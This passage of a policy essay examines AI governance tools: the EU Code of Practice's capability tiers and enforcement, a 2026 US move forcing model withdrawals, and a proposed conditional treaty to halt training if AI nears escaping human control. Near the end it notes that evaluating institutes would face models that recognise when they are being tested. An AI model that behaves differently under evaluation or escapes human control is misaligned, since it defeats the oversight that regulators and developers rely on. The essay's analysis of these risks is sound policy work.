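The Code also addresses several complaints about the voluntary policies. For the most serious risks, a company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one its model hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards each tier would need. Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 would have been hard to reconcile with this requirement. The company must also estimate when it will reach the next tier, include a safety margin, and look for risks beyond a fixed list. The Code requires the estimates of probability and severity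 that Campos had asked for, though it accepts a label such as "moderate" in place of a number. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the tiers as a form of pre-commitment, because companies must settle which capabilities are unacceptable before they have a model to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

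But the company itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and explains the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies could follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions from identical evidence.

The timing is also poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the laboratory. Companies must fully assess a model at least before putting it on the market. During development they can rely on lighter tests, at points they choose, unless the results warrant more. A model like Astra, which OpenAI considered dangerous before release, could do harm before the full assessment was due.

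The Code is clearly better than the state laws on amendments. A company that updates its framework must log what changed and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must also remain at least "state-of-the-art". The Code doesn't ban weaker safeguards, but a company that adopted them while its rivals kept stronger ones would have trouble meeting that test. If the whole industry weakened its safeguards, the test might become easier to meet.

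The most important difference is that following the Code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. The AI Act separately requires companies to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle accept that a company kept every promise in its framework and still find that it had done too little. This standard is vague, but companies don't set it themselves. The duty also covers Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code, which can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

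Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. If each month of delay costs the company $1 billion, that fine equals the cost of about six weeks of delay, compared with less than an hour for California's fine.

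The AI Office can easily establish that a company has no tiers or never sent in its justification. Showing that a detailed justification is too optimistic is harder, because the Office's staff would have to win an argument about uncertain evidence with the company that built the model and ran most of the tests. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit expanded to 100 people. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that no one at the AI Office had the job of monitoring the frontier of AI development.

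The European Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice", and there is a good case for starting that way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's actions in its first months will influence whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. The rule about acceptable risk is real, but for now it is much easier to enforce as a rule about process. Even a recall might not stop a company from training its model, since it could keep the model out of Europe and continue the work elsewhere.

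### Power without a published threshold

In 2026, the US federal government showed that it could get a model withdrawn without any of these mechanisms. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

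The federal government stopped two models without having published a threshold for doing so. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This is almost the reverse of state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish thresholds but gives the state no power to stop a model that crosses one.

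A company can't escape this kind of power by editing its own policy, and the government doesn't need to wait for a trigger that somebody thought of years earlier. The June episode weakens the claim that nobody could make a leading developer pull a model at short notice.

It's a poor replacement for if-then commitments, though. A security team can't spend two years preparing for a requirement it has never seen, so companies lose the pressure to prepare early. A company that has withdrawn a model may not know what would let it resume, and its rivals can't tell whether officials would treat them the same way. Outsiders also can't distinguish a halt based on good evidence from one based on a political quarrel. The June decision may have been right, but people without access to the government's reasons have little basis for judging it.

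A weak federal statute might also remove duties that companies already have under state law, depending on how Congress wrote it. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### A treaty that waits for a danger sign

Each of these measures leaves some developers outside the government's reach. In late 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty to address this. Countries would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI gets too close to escaping human control. The signatories would have to include at least the United States and China. Public AI safety institutes, such as the British and American ones, would decide what counts as too close.

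Until then, work would continue. Even afterwards, developers could continue working on narrow systems, such as systems for climate modelling or finding medicines. They could build more general ones if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year. The proposal compares this figure with the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. A limit of 0.002 percent is five times stricter than the core damage limit that Campos cited.

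The treaty has advantages over a company's promise. A company that stops knows that its domestic rivals have to stop too, so it no longer needs an escape clause in case they continue. Its managers can't rewrite the rule or decide for themselves that a model falls just short of the threshold. Because the burdens come later, governments that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous might still sign.

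The institutes would also struggle to measure the trigger, because they would face the same saturated tests and the same models that recognise when someone is testing them. They could also come under political pressure, although the proposers consider them independent because they are public bodies rather than AI companies. A government that fears falling behind another country may not want to hear that its best company has to stop, and a public official could then feel the same pressure from a minister that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic.

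The voting rule would strongly affect both how many dangerous models are caught and how many safe ones are halted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three institutes each have a 70 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model in time and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If any one of them can order a halt, they catch about 97 percent of dangerous models but halt work on about 27 percent of safe ones. If all three must agree, they halt only 0.1 percent of safe models but catch only about 34 percent of dangerous ones. These figures assume that the institutes make independent mistakes. In practice, they might use the same tests and make the same mistakes.

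Ending the halt could be harder still. A risk of 0.002 percent a year is one in 50,000. If a clean record were the only evidence, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of it to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI model's aims, so the treaty might become an indefinite ban on advanced general systems once triggered. Some supporters would probably welcome that, but governments should know about the possibility before they sign.

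The rivalry between companies would also become a rivalry between states. If both governments really want a joint halt, the treaty can assure each that the other will stop too. But a government that would rather race can refuse to sign, cheat or withdraw, and no higher authority can fine it as the Commission can fine a company. The proposers argue that signatories would have an interest in checking on one another and in preventing uncontrollable AI from being built elsewhere. One reader replied, "How, exactly?" Inspectors would still need a method for finding large training runs and telling unsafe ones from permitted work. The governments would have to agree on that method before the danger sign appeared, because a government that suspected its rival of continuing would have a strong reason to restart its own training.
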